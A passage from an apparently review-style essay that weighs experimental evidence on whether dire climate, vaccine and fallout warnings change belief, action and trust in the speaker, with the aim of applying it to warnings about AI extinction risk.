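*Appeal to fear in health care* summarises the 1953 study by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach that began research on fear appeals. Besides inattention and avoidance, they described people becoming aggressive towards the communicator, probably by rejecting his arguments. That reaction is the closest to a credibility cost, but it was no longer a focus by the time of the large meta-analyses. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled attitudes to the danger or the recommended response, such as whether people think a behaviour is wise or foolish.

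The pooled experiments also provide little evidence on how the speaker's identity affects the response to a warning. Tannenbaum and colleagues expected fear appeals to work better when they come from a respected institution or a close friend than from a company with something to gain, but could not test this because most studies gave too little information about the source. The sources also varied little, since many of the messages were public service announcements. The results therefore don't cover warnings from an AI executive or a campaigner who seeks donations.

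Most of the experiments were also short. In the analysis of delays, 194 of 244 samples had outcomes from the same day as the message. An exaggerated warning might persuade people that day but leave fewer of them believing the speaker's next warning a year later, and a same-day study would record only the persuasion.

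## Experiments on dire climate messages: belief, concern and action

Climate change resembles AI extinction risk more closely than smoking or tetanus does, because some campaigners describe it as a threat to civilisation and nobody can remove the danger alone. Psychologists have run experiments on dire climate messages, mostly to test whether people believe them and would act on them. The experiments usually cited as proof that such messages backfire are among the smallest.

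### Just-world belief and the 2011 experiments

Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, tried to explain why American belief in global warming had stalled while the evidence for it grew. They proposed that the cause was the belief in a just world, which Lerner had described.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes a first experiment with 97 Berkeley undergraduates. The students reported their political attitudes and their scepticism about global warming, and rated statements such as "by and large, people get what they deserve". Each then read a news article that opened with findings from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. For half of the students the article ended with apocalyptic consequences, and for the other half it ended with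 possible solutions, such as technology to reduce carbon emissions.

Among students with a strong belief in a just world, the apocalyptic ending increased scepticism and the hopeful ending reduced it. Accounts differ on whether the endings affected the other students. Jarrett (2011), in *Apocalyptic climate change warnings can be counter-productive*, reports that the hopeful article reduced scepticism regardless of readers' just-world belief. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, which Feinberg also co-wrote, describe effects only among the strong believers.

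The 2021 paper calls both articles dire but says that only one presented the problem as solvable. On that description, Feinberg and Willer compared a dire warning that offered a solution with one that did not, and did not test whether a dire warning does worse than a mild one. Students who read the hopeful ending also had more faith that science could solve the problem, which is close to what Witte called response efficacy. Her theory would therefore predict much the same average result. Only the difference between strong and weak believers in a just world favours Feinberg and Willer's explanation over hers.

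The second experiment tested whether just-world belief causes the reaction. Feinberg and Willer recruited 45 people through Craigslist and gave them what looked like a word puzzle. Kaplan reports in *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* that half of them unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" and the rest unscrambled sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail". Participants then answered questions about climate change on a six-point scale, such as how solid the evidence for warming is, before and after watching two Environmental Defense Fund videos. One shows a train speeding towards a small girl, and the other shows anxious children imitating a ticking clock while describing the devastation to come. Those given the just-world sentences reported 29% more scepticism than the others and were 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprints.

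Everyone in this experiment saw the dire videos, so it cannot show that a milder video would have done better. It is also unclear what the comparison group had been thinking about, because Jarrett says their sentences had nothing to do with justice. If Kaplan is right, some of the gap may exist because the puzzle made some people more cynical, and so more ready to believe in a catastrophe. The percentages are not very informative either, because they depend on how the researchers numbered the answers. A rise from 2.0 to 2.58 is 29% on a scale from one to six, but it would be 58% if the same answers were numbered from zero to five.

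Forty-five people is also a very small sample for testing a manipulation as subtle as a word puzzle. With 22 or 23 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, which is twice the average effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals. An experiment of this size will miss most effects of ordinary size and will tend to overestimate those it detects.

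By 2021 Feinberg and Willer themselves had written, with Abeles and Jan Voelkel, that their original studies were underpowered, that public opinion on climate change had since shifted, and that the influential results needed reassessment. They proposed several replications with 6,860 people in total, nearly fifty times as many as in 2011, some repeating the original procedure and others testing the same idea in a new way. The proposal is not evidence that the original effects are false, but an effect that its own discoverers say needs checking is a poor basis for a general rule against dire warnings.

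The proposal also separates two properties of a message that the 2011 articles had combined. It defines a dire message as one that emphasises negative consequences and a solvable message as one that emphasises potential solutions. Willer and colleagues note that psychologists disagree on whether the two properties interact. Researchers need to vary them independently to find out whether dire content does any harm, just as Peters and colleagues required threat and efficacy to be varied independently.

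### A gloomy message in 63 countries

In a much larger experiment, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short messages and exercises intended to strengthen belief in climate change and action against it. The researchers chose them from suggestions by behavioural scientists around the world. One used "doom and gloom" messaging about the consequences of climate change to arouse negative emotions. Between July 2022 and July 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the 11 or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*, so each group had roughly 5,000 people.

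Afterwards everyone answered four questions about belief, such as whether climate change poses a serious threat to humanity, and nine about policies such as carbon taxes and public transport. People who used social media said whether they would share a post about cutting out meat and dairy at two meals out of three, which, according to the post, could reduce food-related emissions by 60%. Finally, participants could do a tedious task to fund real tree planting. On each page, they had to pick out the numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit from a set of 60. The team paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight.

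| Outcome | Most effective message | Effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief (0 to 100) | Making climate change feel close: up 2.3 points | None on average |
| Policy support (0 to 100) | Writing a letter to a future adult: up 2.6 points | None on average, but a fall among doubters |
| Willingness to share the post | The gloomy message: up 12.1% | Up 12.1% |
| Pages of the tree-planting task | None did better than the control passage | Apparently fewer pages |

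The team wrote in Scientific American that gloom can induce helplessness and also motivate people to spread the word. The rise in sharing was large for this experiment and extended to people who generally did not believe in climate change. Every group saw the same post, which contained a practical tip, so the gloomy message made people more willing to share a remedy, not the gloomy message itself. Participants only had to say that they would share the post, which takes much less effort than searching through pages of numbers.

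Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the gloomy message may have reduced tree planting because an individual's contribution seems futile against so large a problem. Critics of doom-laden messages would expect such a failure of response efficacy. But an upbeat message that invited people to work together also seemed to reduce tree planting, as did the letter to a future adult and the exercise that made climate change feel close. Despair is unlikely to explain all four results.

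The messages that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest to complete. Participants probably had limited time for the survey, and the tree-planting task came last. When the team adjusted for time in an exploratory analysis, five of the 11 messages increased tree planting, though the gloomy one did not, and some negative effects remained. Half of the participants completed all eight pages of the task, so it could not measure any extra effort they might have made. I would conclude from this evidence that gloom did not make people work harder, but not that it makes them give up.

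The fall in policy support is harder to dismiss. The gloomy message reduced support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was between 0 and 65 on the 100-point scale. This is better evidence of backfire than the 2011 experiments provide, because the study is much bigger. However, the team did not ask people what they believed before they read the message, so it estimated their initial belief with a statistical model. Average belief was 85.7, so doubters were a small part of the sample. And with 11 messages, four outcomes and a range of initial beliefs to examine, a few reversals could appear by chance.

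If the reversal is real, the same message made doubters more willing to share a tip about food but less willing to support climate policy, possibly because several of the policies were new taxes on fuel, airlines and meat, which restrict people in a way that a tip does not. That would fit Brehm's idea of reactance, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

Responding to the 2011 findings, Keith Gaby, communications director for climate at the Environmental Defense Fund, defended dire messages to Kaplan. He said that strong messages have a place in activating people who already agree, and that the charity had aimed one of its advertisements at Congress. He said he would certainly have considered the findings for a campaign to change sceptics' minds. The 63-country results roughly fit his distinction between believers and doubters. They give campaigners some reason to use gloom when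 they want supporters to spread the word, and to avoid it when they want doubters to accept a carbon tax.

The message that increased belief the most told people that climate change was already causing widespread harm, described two recent disasters in their region, and asked them to write about how the consequences would affect their families and communities. Americans, for example, read about hurricanes that had killed 232 people. The harm was grave, but it was also specific, close and already visible, so readers could check it against what they knew. They can't do this with apocalyptic warnings, which describe an outcome nobody has seen.

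Experts did not foresee many of these effects. In a linked study, academics and members of the public predicted how each message would affect Americans. The academics did better on belief and policy support, but neither group predicted the effects on tree planting accurately compared with simple rules such as assuming no effect. Psychologists' confident claims that doom-laden messages paralyse or rouse people therefore deserve some caution.

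### Crisis, emergency and scientific agreement

Some researchers have changed only a word or a sentence of a message. This is a weak version of apocalyptic framing, but it keeps the rest of the message the same, whereas the 2011 articles differed in other ways too.

In *Should We Change the Term We Use for “Climate Change”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024) randomly assigned 5,137 US residents to questions about "climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate justice". People found "climate change" and "global warming" the most familiar and the most concerning, and "climate justice" the least. "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency" fell in between, and did not make the problem seem more urgent than the two most familiar terms did. Willingness to support climate-friendly policies or eat less red meat varied less between the terms and was lowest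 for "climate justice".

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues think a term's familiarity matters more than how dramatic it sounds. In further analyses, people who found a term unfamiliar were generally less likely to express concern, urgency or willingness to act. This is a correlation, and people with little interest in the climate probably know fewer of the terms and care less. Either way, "crisis" and "emergency" did no better than the plainer terms, so a speaker who uses them to sound more serious takes on any risk to his credibility without a visible benefit.

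Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, came closer to the comparison needed to test for credibility costs. They showed 10,527 people in 27 countries either a control message, a message that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, or the same message plus a statement that 88% agree it is a crisis. The 88% figure came from a survey of IPCC authors. The last two messages differed only in the crisis claim.

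The 97% message corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement by a fair amount (d = 0.47). It changed their own beliefs much less (0.06 to 0.10), barely affected worry (0.05, with an interval that included zero) and did not directly raise support for public action. Adding the crisis figure made no difference, even to belief that climate change is a crisis.

The figure may have had no effect because it was close to what participants already believed. Before reading anything, they underestimated agreement that human-caused climate change is real by 12 percentage points on average, but agreement that it is a crisis by only four. Their guesses for the two were nearly the same, at about 85% and 84%. German participants slightly overestimated agreement that it is a crisis. Many people would find the claim that AI could cause human extinction much more surprising, so this result does not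 show that such a claim would have no effect.

Both messages corrected estimates more among people with less trust in climate scientists and among people on the political right, groups in which one might expect a warning to backfire. Perhaps they had more to learn, since larger misperceptions went with larger effects. Geiger and colleagues had predicted that the 97% message would work better on people who trusted the scientists more. People who distrust a group of experts can still accept a factual claim about what those experts think.

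### Hopeful and fearful messages

Recent experiments have also compared hope with fear. In *Can you picture it?*, Troy and colleagues gave American adults descriptions of a good climate future, a bad one, or both, and asked about their intentions to act. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They also measured emotions, how well people could imagine a good future, and counterarguing, which means mentally objecting to a message while reading it.

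In *Can you picture it?*, neither cautionary nor hopeful descriptions were simply better. The cautionary description motivated action through fear, while the hopeful ones had both risks and benefits. Counterarguing could interfere with the response the researchers wanted. People's reactions also depended on whether they already thought that citizens acting together, or the government, could achieve anything. Collective efficacy therefore seems to matter, a possibility the pooled fear-appeal experiments had not tested. The claim that fear led to action is less secure than the other findings, because researchers can randomly assign messages but not how much fear each reader feels.

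*The Stanford Daily* reported a result more favourable to hope in *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). The article covers *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026), by Feinberg, Willer, Vlasceanu and others, which tested 17 short exercises on 31,324 US residents to see which would promote public, political and financial advocacy on climate change. Such advocacy is closer to what someone warning of extinction usually wants from an audience than recycling or eating less meat.

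A positive message, such as an appeal to pride, can also describe a serious danger, however. One of the 17 exercises asked people to write about why protecting the environment is patriotic. In the 63-country experiment, a message that called environmental protection patriotic also told Americans that floods put a quarter of them at risk of losing their homes. An advantage for positive messages would therefore not show that speakers should play down the danger.

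### One reading, online, with no named speaker

Almost all of these experiments measured the effect of one message on one occasion. People who follow the news have met dire climate messages for years, and repetition may change how they respond. Geiger and colleagues found a hint of this, as their messages had less effect on people who had already heard them. None of the experiments followed people who heard a similar warning every month while the worst outcome failed to arrive, which is when one would most expect a speaker to lose trust.

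Surveys also pay or ask people to read messages they might otherwise skip, which makes avoidance hard to observe. Of the 83,927 people who completed the 63-country study, Vlasceanu and colleagues dropped 29% because they failed an attention check or did not complete the practice page correctly. One of those checks came after the message. If a gloomy message made some people stop paying attention, the analysis may have excluded them.

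The samples were also unusually receptive in some ways. Over two-thirds of the participants in the 27-country study had a university degree, and more than four-fifths lived in towns or cities. Vlasceanu and colleagues argue that convenience samples are adequate for estimating the effects of a message, though not for estimating what a country thinks. That is reasonable when a message affects everyone in much the same way, but it is less reassuring here because the gloomy message seems to have affected doubters and believers differently.

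Most of the outcomes were things people said they would do. The main exception was the tree-planting task, where gloomy messages looked worst. But the task took only a few minutes, and Vlasceanu and colleagues question whether the results would carry over to donations or other behaviour that does not require people to give their time.

These experiments provide less evidence about trust in the speaker than about belief, concern or action. Often participants saw only a newspaper-style article, a survey text or a charity's video, with no clear speaker to trust. Geiger and colleagues measured trust in climate scientists, but they used it to explain who responded to the messages, not to test whether the messages changed that trust. The scepticism in the 2011 experiments is also ambiguous, because someone who rated the evidence for warming as less solid after a frightening video may have become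 less worried about the climate, less inclined to believe the charity, or both. Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart, who tested the words "crisis" and "emergency" in news stories, are among the few researchers who also asked readers how credible they found the stories.

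## Experiments that measured trust in the speaker

A few researchers have shown different people different versions of a warning or scientific message and asked how much they trusted the person or organisation behind it. Most of these experiments concern climate change. The clearest losses of trust came from messages that pressured readers or dwelt on frightening detail, and even those losses were small. Some changes to the messages that scientists had feared would damage their credibility did no visible harm, and others helped.

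### Dramatic words and displays of emotion

Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante*, showed people Twitter posts of news stories that used the term "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The American environmental news site Grist reported a sample of more than 2,300. The posts appeared under the Associated Press's handle and showed a headline, a picture and the opening of the story, according to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle*. The stories covered impacts such as wildfires, actions such as states' climate plans, or both.

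Feldman and Hart found that "climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy than "climate change" did. They found no such loss for "climate crisis". Neither term changed readers' fear, hope, support for climate policy or intention to take political action, which agrees with what Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found.

According to Grist, the word may have sounded alarmist. If so, this is a credibility cost in the strict sense, because the versions differed only in that term. But the readers were judging a news report, and people may expect plainer language from a news agency than from a campaigner. Feldman also suspected that many readers no longer notice these terms. By one count, "climate emergency" became 76 times more common between 2018 and 2021.

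The subject of the story mattered more than the term. Readers found stories about solutions more credible and resisted them less, while stories about impacts raised fear and lowered hope. But a story about a wildfire and a story about a state's climate plan report different facts, so the difference in credibility may have nothing to do with how grim the stories are.

Scientists also worry about showing their feelings. In 2022 police arrested Peter Kalmus, a NASA climate scientist, for chaining himself to a JPMorgan bank in Los Angeles, where he gave an emotional speech about a coming catastrophe. In *Narratives of hope and concern*, van Eck and van der Meer (2025) tested whether showing emotion makes a scientist less credible. They wrote six versions of a blog post by a fictitious Professor Wilson and randomly assigned 882 Americans to read one.

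In the pessimistic versions, Wilson was "extremely scared" because he foresaw how hard it would be for society to change. In the optimistic ones, he was confident that people could limit the danger for his children's sake, and in the neutral ones he only raised the question. Van Eck and van der Meer also varied one paragraph, in which Wilson either gave facts or described a heatwave that had closed his children's school. Readers rated him on eight qualities, including competence, honesty, sincerity and care for society.

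Neither the emotion nor the personal story significantly lowered the speaker's credibility, which rose only when the emotion suited the kind of narrative. Van Eck and van der Meer had suggested beforehand that personal stories would work better with emotion, and that a factual account without emotion would fit people's traditional picture of a scientist.

This is fairly reassuring for a scientist who wants to admit that he is frightened, but an experiment of this size can miss small losses of trust. With about 294 people reading each emotional tone, it had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations or more, which is larger than most effects in this literature. Wilson's fear was about whether society would act, and he did not predict a worse climate in the pessimistic versions than in the others, so the experiment tested the effect of expressing alarm, not of predicting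 a larger catastrophe.

Aggression may affect readers differently from an admission of fear, because an aggressive scientist is attacking somebody, possibly the reader, rather than describing his own feelings. Van Eck and van der Meer cite earlier work suggesting that an aggressive style in climate science blogs can provoke reactance and violate readers' expectations.

### Informing, persuading and advocating

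People may trust a scientist less when the scientist wants something from them. Anna Rabinovich, Thomas Morton and Megan Birney tested this in 2012 with two small experiments, according to *Perceived Motives of Scientists Affect Believability of Climate Science*, a summary by the North American Association for Environmental Education. They told some of 57 people that climate scientists' main function was to inform the public, and told the rest that it was to persuade the public. Those who read about persuasion trusted the scientists less and were less willing to take part in environmental activities, even though the researchers had not shown them any message from a scientist.

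The team then gave 114 other people one of the same descriptions, followed by a text on the consequences of climate change that participants believed climate scientists had written. One version listed facts. The other, meant to be persuasive, preceded each fact with a false claim that the fact corrected. People who expected scientists to inform them responded better to the list, and people who expected persuasion responded better to the persuasive text.

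This evidence suggests that a warning reduces trust when it clashes with the role listeners have given the speaker. A campaigner who admits to campaigning should therefore lose less trust than a supposedly neutral expert who turns out to be promoting a cause. The evidence is thin, because the second experiment had fewer than 30 people in each of its four groups, and a list of myths and corrections is a very mild form of persuasion.

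Larger studies have had more favorable results for scientists who take sides. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) cites 2021 research by Cologna and colleagues, in which 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. Advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective but no less honest or trustworthy, and people were more likely to think he was acting in society's interest.

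In van Sebille's own experiment, 996 Dutch adults read a short text by a fictitious professor of ecology and climate. The neutral version explained that gardens full of plants keep a city cooler than tiled ones. The advocating version added about a hundred words, in which the professor said what he believed as a scientist and admitted that the precise impact of climate policy is hard to calculate. He also told everyone to remove their garden tiles and said he had removed his own. Readers rated him on nine qualities taken from McCroskey and Teven's questionnaire.

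Readers rated the advocate higher (p = 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a gap in about one in 200 experiments). By a rough calculation from the published figures, the gap was about 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.18 standard deviations. It was clearest in how sensitive readers thought he was, while his scores for expertise, competence and trustworthiness did not differ reliably between versions. Garden owners who read the advocating text felt no more called to do anything about their gardens.

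The gain varied with people's concern about climate change. Relative to the neutral author, the advocate fared better among people with a lot of concern than among people with little (p = 0.029), as the Bayesian account of trust predicts. Van Sebille and colleagues call the effect small and warn that it may not be causal.

Garden tiles are also among the least controversial subjects in climate policy. Van Eck and van der Meer borrowed Professor Wilson from a 2017 study by Kotcher and colleagues, which showed people social media posts in which a scientist advocated various things. His credibility fell only when he advocated nuclear energy. The Dutch professor had another advantage because he had already done what he was asking of others. Attari and colleagues found in 2016 that people trust a scientist much less if they hear that his own carbon footprint is large.

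In 2020, Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland found that people who received a message about the need for changes in individual behaviour or public policy tended to trust climate scientists less, according to the research plan *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026). This conflicts with van Sebille's finding if all advocacy affects trust in the same way. The two results fit together better if the effect depends on how much people are asked to give up. Digging up a few tiles is easy and voluntary, whereas changes in people's habits or in the law may take away something they want to keep, which is when Brehm's theory predicts resentment.

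The wording of a demand also has an effect. Ma's doctoral dissertation at the University of Oklahoma, *The Effects of Controlling Language, Fear, and Disgust* (2021), tested messages urging people to get vaccinated against COVID-19. The 447 American participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, read either forceful or milder versions. Ma measured trust with 12 pairs of opposites adapted from McCroskey and Teven, such as "unintelligent" and "intelligent".

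People who read the forceful messages felt more pressured than those who read the milder ones, scoring 4.22 against 3.24 on a seven-point scale whose items included the statement that the message was trying to manipulate them. They rated the source only slightly less credible, at 5.22 against 5.40, a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation. Most participants were inclined to get vaccinated, and people seem to tolerate a good deal of bossiness from someone whose advice they broadly accept.

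Van Eck and van der Meer mention another study in which scientists' reputations suffered when they presented policy conclusions as imperatives. The Dutch professor's instruction about tiles was also an imperative, but it didn't hurt his reputation. This may be because the stakes were low or because he admitted uncertainty. His text changed too many things at once to tell which of them readers liked.

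### Admitting uncertainty

People who warn of catastrophe seldom know how likely or how severe it would be, so they must decide how much uncertainty to admit. *How uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm credibility* (De Witte, 2019), a Stanford news release, describes an experiment by Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and others with a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. All of them read a prediction of sea level rise from global warming. Some read only the most likely figure, such as 4 feet in the next hundred years. Others also read a worst case, such as 7 feet, and others read both a worst case and a best case, such as 1 foot, along with the most likely figure.

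Adding both cases raised the share of people who reported high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points, compared with giving the most likely figure alone. But half of the participants also read that storm surge could make the impacts of sea level rise worse in unpredictable ways. That sentence left the share 4.9 points lower than among people who had read only the most likely figure. The pattern held across education levels and political parties.

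Howe advised talking about uncertainty that has predictable bounds and not overwhelming people with factors that nobody can quantify. But in the sentence about storm surge, the scientists both admitted ignorance and told people that things might be worse than the forecast. Either could have reduced trust in the scientists, and the experiment could not separate the two effects. People who warn of extinction often do both, saying that the outcome could be the worst imaginable and that they can't describe exactly how it would happen.

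The second figure is also uncertain. If the six combinations of texts had equal numbers of readers, each had about 196, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least 4.9 points between two groups of that size roughly three times in ten. The evidence that the gain disappeared is stronger than the evidence of a loss.

De Witte gives no figure for the people who read the worst case without the best one, the group that matters most here because apocalyptic framing in effect leaves out the best case. If trust rose only when scientists gave both ends of the range, a speaker who mentions only the catastrophe would miss that gain, even if he lost no trust.

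Other experiments have generally found that candour helps a speaker's credibility. Koetke and colleagues (2024), cited in the plan for the 20-intervention study, found that people trusted a fictitious virologist and a fictitious climate scientist more when the scientists acknowledged the limits of their knowledge. A 2023 study cited in the same plan found that people tended to credit scientists with more expertise when the scientists presented both sides of an argument. Admitting uncertainty has a positive effect on average, but the effect depends heavily on context, and some studies have found a loss of trust.

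### What a claim teaches people about its source

The experiments described so far varied how someone spoke. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) varied only how many scientists agreed, and asked what people concluded about the scientists. Of their 2,545 American participants, 847 were in a control group that received no other information. Each of them considered five hypothetical surveys, in which 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. At each level, they rated their own belief in human-caused climate change, and the skill and bias of scientists on both sides. Skill meant the ability to detect the truth, and bias meant a tendency to take a position regardless of the evidence.

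Each additional percentage point of agreement among scientists raised belief in human-caused climate change by 0.24 points on a 100-point scale. It also raised the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11. Going from an even split to near-unanimity therefore raised perceived skill by about seven points and perceived bias by about five. Orchinik and colleagues point out that this is a reasonable response. Experts may all agree because they are good at finding the truth or because they share a bias, and a listener who can't tell which should raise her estimate of both.

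In the worked example of Bayesian updating, the listener judged only whether the speaker was careful. Real listeners may become more confident in a speaker's ability while also becoming more suspicious of his agenda. A researcher who asks a single question about trust could then find no change, because the two effects cancel out.

However, the rise in suspicion may be less general than the rise in perceived skill. When the team repeated the exercise with 521 people on one online platform and 1,446 on another, greater agreement again made the scientists in the majority seem more skilled. In the larger sample, it had little effect on any other judgement of the scientists.

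Orchinik and colleagues also report that a step from 97% to 99% agreement reduced belief in climate change for 54% of participants. A good part of this movement is probably noise. Two extra points of agreement should raise the average person's belief by only about half a point, so small random differences between one answer and the next would make many people's belief appear to fall. Belief also fell for 42% of participants after a step from 50% to 75%, which should raise it by about six points. Some of the movement is not noise, since people whose belief fell also tended to lower their rating of the majority's skill.

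The remaining 1,698 participants read an extra paragraph. One version described the long history and foundations of climate science. It raised the perceived skill of the scientists in agreement by about two points and belief in climate change by 2.4. The other described the institutions that restrain bias in the field. It may have raised perceived skill by a similar amount, but it hardly changed perceived bias. Speakers whom listeners suspect of an agenda may therefore gain more by explaining how they know what they claim than by insisting that they are impartial.

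### Frightening content

Of these studies, Ma's vaccine experiment comes closest to testing whether fear reduces trust in the messenger. She varied how forceful, how frightening and how disgusting the messages were, which gave eight combinations. All of them described the consequences of infection in words and pictures and told readers that vaccination works. Ma chose the texts from 32 drafts tested on 497 other people. They rated the frightening drafts only somewhat more frightening than the mild ones (5.63 against 5.33 on a seven-point scale), so the experiment compared alarming messages with slightly more alarming ones.

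The more frightening messages lowered the source's credibility from 5.45 to 5.16, and the more disgusting ones lowered it from 5.41 to 5.21. On average, neither kind changed people's intention to get vaccinated. Fear reduced trust by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is the cleanest evidence of lost credibility in any of these experiments.

Witte's theory does not explain this loss very well, because these readers learned that the vaccine was effective. Participants who felt more afraid also rated the source as more credible. Ratings were lower among participants who felt that the message was restricting or manipulating them and who reacted with anger and mental objections. By a rough calculation from Ma's coefficients, those reactions account for about 0.20 points of the 0.29-point loss. Her model leaves another 0.14 points unexplained, and fear offset about 0.04 points.

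So a frightening message may reduce trust because people notice that someone is trying to frighten them. That would also help explain why Professor Wilson could call himself extremely scared without losing trust, since he was reporting his own fear and not obviously trying to frighten the reader. But no experiment here directly compared reporting fear with trying to cause it, and the breakdown of Ma's result is correlational. The breakdown is also partly circular, because anyone who agrees that a message is meant to manipulate them has already lost some trust in its writer.

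There are other reasons for caution. Ma discarded 117 of the 564 people she recruited because they had not completed the study as instructed. She also adjusted the trust scores for readers' ratings of message quality, which they gave after reading the messages. If the frightening content affected those ratings, the adjustment could distort the comparison, although her pilot studies found no difference in quality between the more and less frightening texts.

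A Cold War experiment came closer to apocalyptic subject matter. In 1965 Murray Hewgill and Gerald Miller played a taped interview to 90 members of a parent-teacher association in Flint, Michigan. The speaker argued that communities should build shared shelters against nuclear fallout rather than family shelters. The frightening version contained 13 statements about injury or death to the listener's spouse and children. Some listeners heard that the speaker was a professor of nuclear research, and others that he was a high school student whose information came from a term paper.

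Hewgill and Miller found that the frightening version of a warning changed attitudes more than the milder one when the speaker was a professor, but that the two did equally well when he was a pupil. They treated credibility as a cause of persuasion, not as something the warning might reduce. They did ask listeners to rate the speaker's competence, trustworthiness and dynamism, but the summary in *The Use Of Fear Appeals* covers only anxiety and attitudes. It suggests that a speaker with high standing can talk about the deaths of people's children and still persuade them, but it doesn't show whether he keeps that standing afterwards.

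### How tone, motive, uncertainty and severity compare

The experiments used different sources, topics and trust questions, so their results cannot be properly ranked. The table gives effect sizes in standard deviations where the published figures allow a rough conversion.

| What the researchers changed | Experiment | Effect on trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| "Climate emergency" in place of "climate change" | Feldman and Hart | Small loss |
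| Emotion or a personal story | Van Eck and van der Meer | No significant loss, and a gain if the two matched |
| Scientists' role: persuading instead of informing | Rabinovich and colleagues | Loss |
| Advocacy on an uncontroversial topic | Van Sebille and colleagues | Gain of about 0.18 |
| Forceful language | Ma | Loss of about 0.13 |
| More frightening content | Ma | Loss of about 0.20 |
| A best and a worst case | Howe and colleagues | 7.9 points more people with high trust |
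| The same, plus unpredictable storm surge | Howe and colleagues | Gain disappears |

Of the four factors, tone by itself seems the least dangerous to a speaker's credibility. A change of term slightly reduced the credibility of a news story, and a study of 882 people detected no loss of trust in a scientist who showed emotion openly. Motive is more dangerous, but mainly when speakers seem to be hiding it or ask listeners to give up something they would hate to lose. Expressing uncertainty helps if the speaker can put limits on it. In Ma's experiment, more severe content reduced trust about as much as advocacy for garden plants increased it.

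The effects may be small partly because people already trusted the speakers. In the Dutch experiment, the professor's average rating was above five out of seven in every version, and fewer than one reader in ten rated him below three. Van Sebille and colleagues acknowledge that ratings so close to the top of the scale leave little room for differences to appear. Academics may be able to express some alarm without losing much trust because people generally trust them. Activists, politicians and company executives start with less trust, and these experiments contain almost no evidence on how a warning affects trust in them.

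Like most of the climate experiments on belief and action, these experiments measured the effect of a single reading, and none measured trust more than once after a warning. Van Sebille and colleagues think that one short text would have hardly any influence weeks or years later, but suggest that continued activism might raise scientists' credibility over time. According to Axios, Feldman and Hart expect that long exposure to the words "crisis" and "emergency" might build support in some audiences and make others disengage.

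The 20-intervention study is meant to do so. Its researchers chose 20 short texts and chatbot conversations from more than a hundred proposals for strengthening Americans' trust in climate scientists. They will measure several aspects of trust in one large sample and retest the five most successful interventions about a week later. They registered the plan in April 2026, before collecting data, and do not appear to have published results yet.

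None of the experiments described here made the comparison that matters most for apocalyptic warnings, which would be to raise the severity of a forecast step by step, from serious harm to human extinction, and measure trust in the speaker at each step. Ma's frightening messages described what the virus does to a patient, Howe's worst case was a few more feet of water, and Hewgill and Miller's listeners heard about the deaths of their own families. These results can't simply be extrapolated to extinction. If reactance causes the loss of trust, a calm statement about extinction might reduce trust no more than a calm one about floods. On the Bayesian account, it should reduce trust more among listeners who find extinction far-fetched.

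The planned study will not settle this either, because all of its interventions are meant to win trust. The closest to a test of it is an interview in which van Sebille mentions the harm climate change does to oceans and people and says he cares about preventing it. The control group will read about neckties, baseball or dancing, so any change in trust could come from the harm he describes, the concern he shows or just hearing from a climate scientist.

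## False alarms and failed predictions of catastrophe

The experiments on trust ended within minutes of the warning, before anyone could know whether it was right. In ordinary life, the predicted date arrives, and people may remember who predicted what. If listeners update their trust in speakers as Bayesians would, each false alarm they remember should make them trust the next warning a little less. The best-known claim that this happens is about climate predictions, but the best evidence comes from weather warnings.

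### Seventy-nine climate predictions

*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviews 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made by public figures since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates given in 48 of them (61%) had passed. All 48 had failed, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a news release from Carnegie Mellon University, where Rode and Fischbeck work.

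The 11 predictions made before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years away, and the 68 made later put it an average of 21 years away, so the average stayed at about 20 years. But at least 37 of the later predictions must have expired by 2020, which means that more than half of that group had deadlines of 20 years or less. Some very distant deadlines pulled the group's average up.

About 43% of the predictions mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their predictions, and other public figures in fewer than half. Rode and Fischbeck also found that predictions with no stated uncertainty had more search results. They suggest that the media are biased against uncertainty rather than against science. Fame may explain part of the pattern, because Prince Charles, described in the release as a serial failed forecaster, would get more search results than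 a professor regardless of what either of them said.

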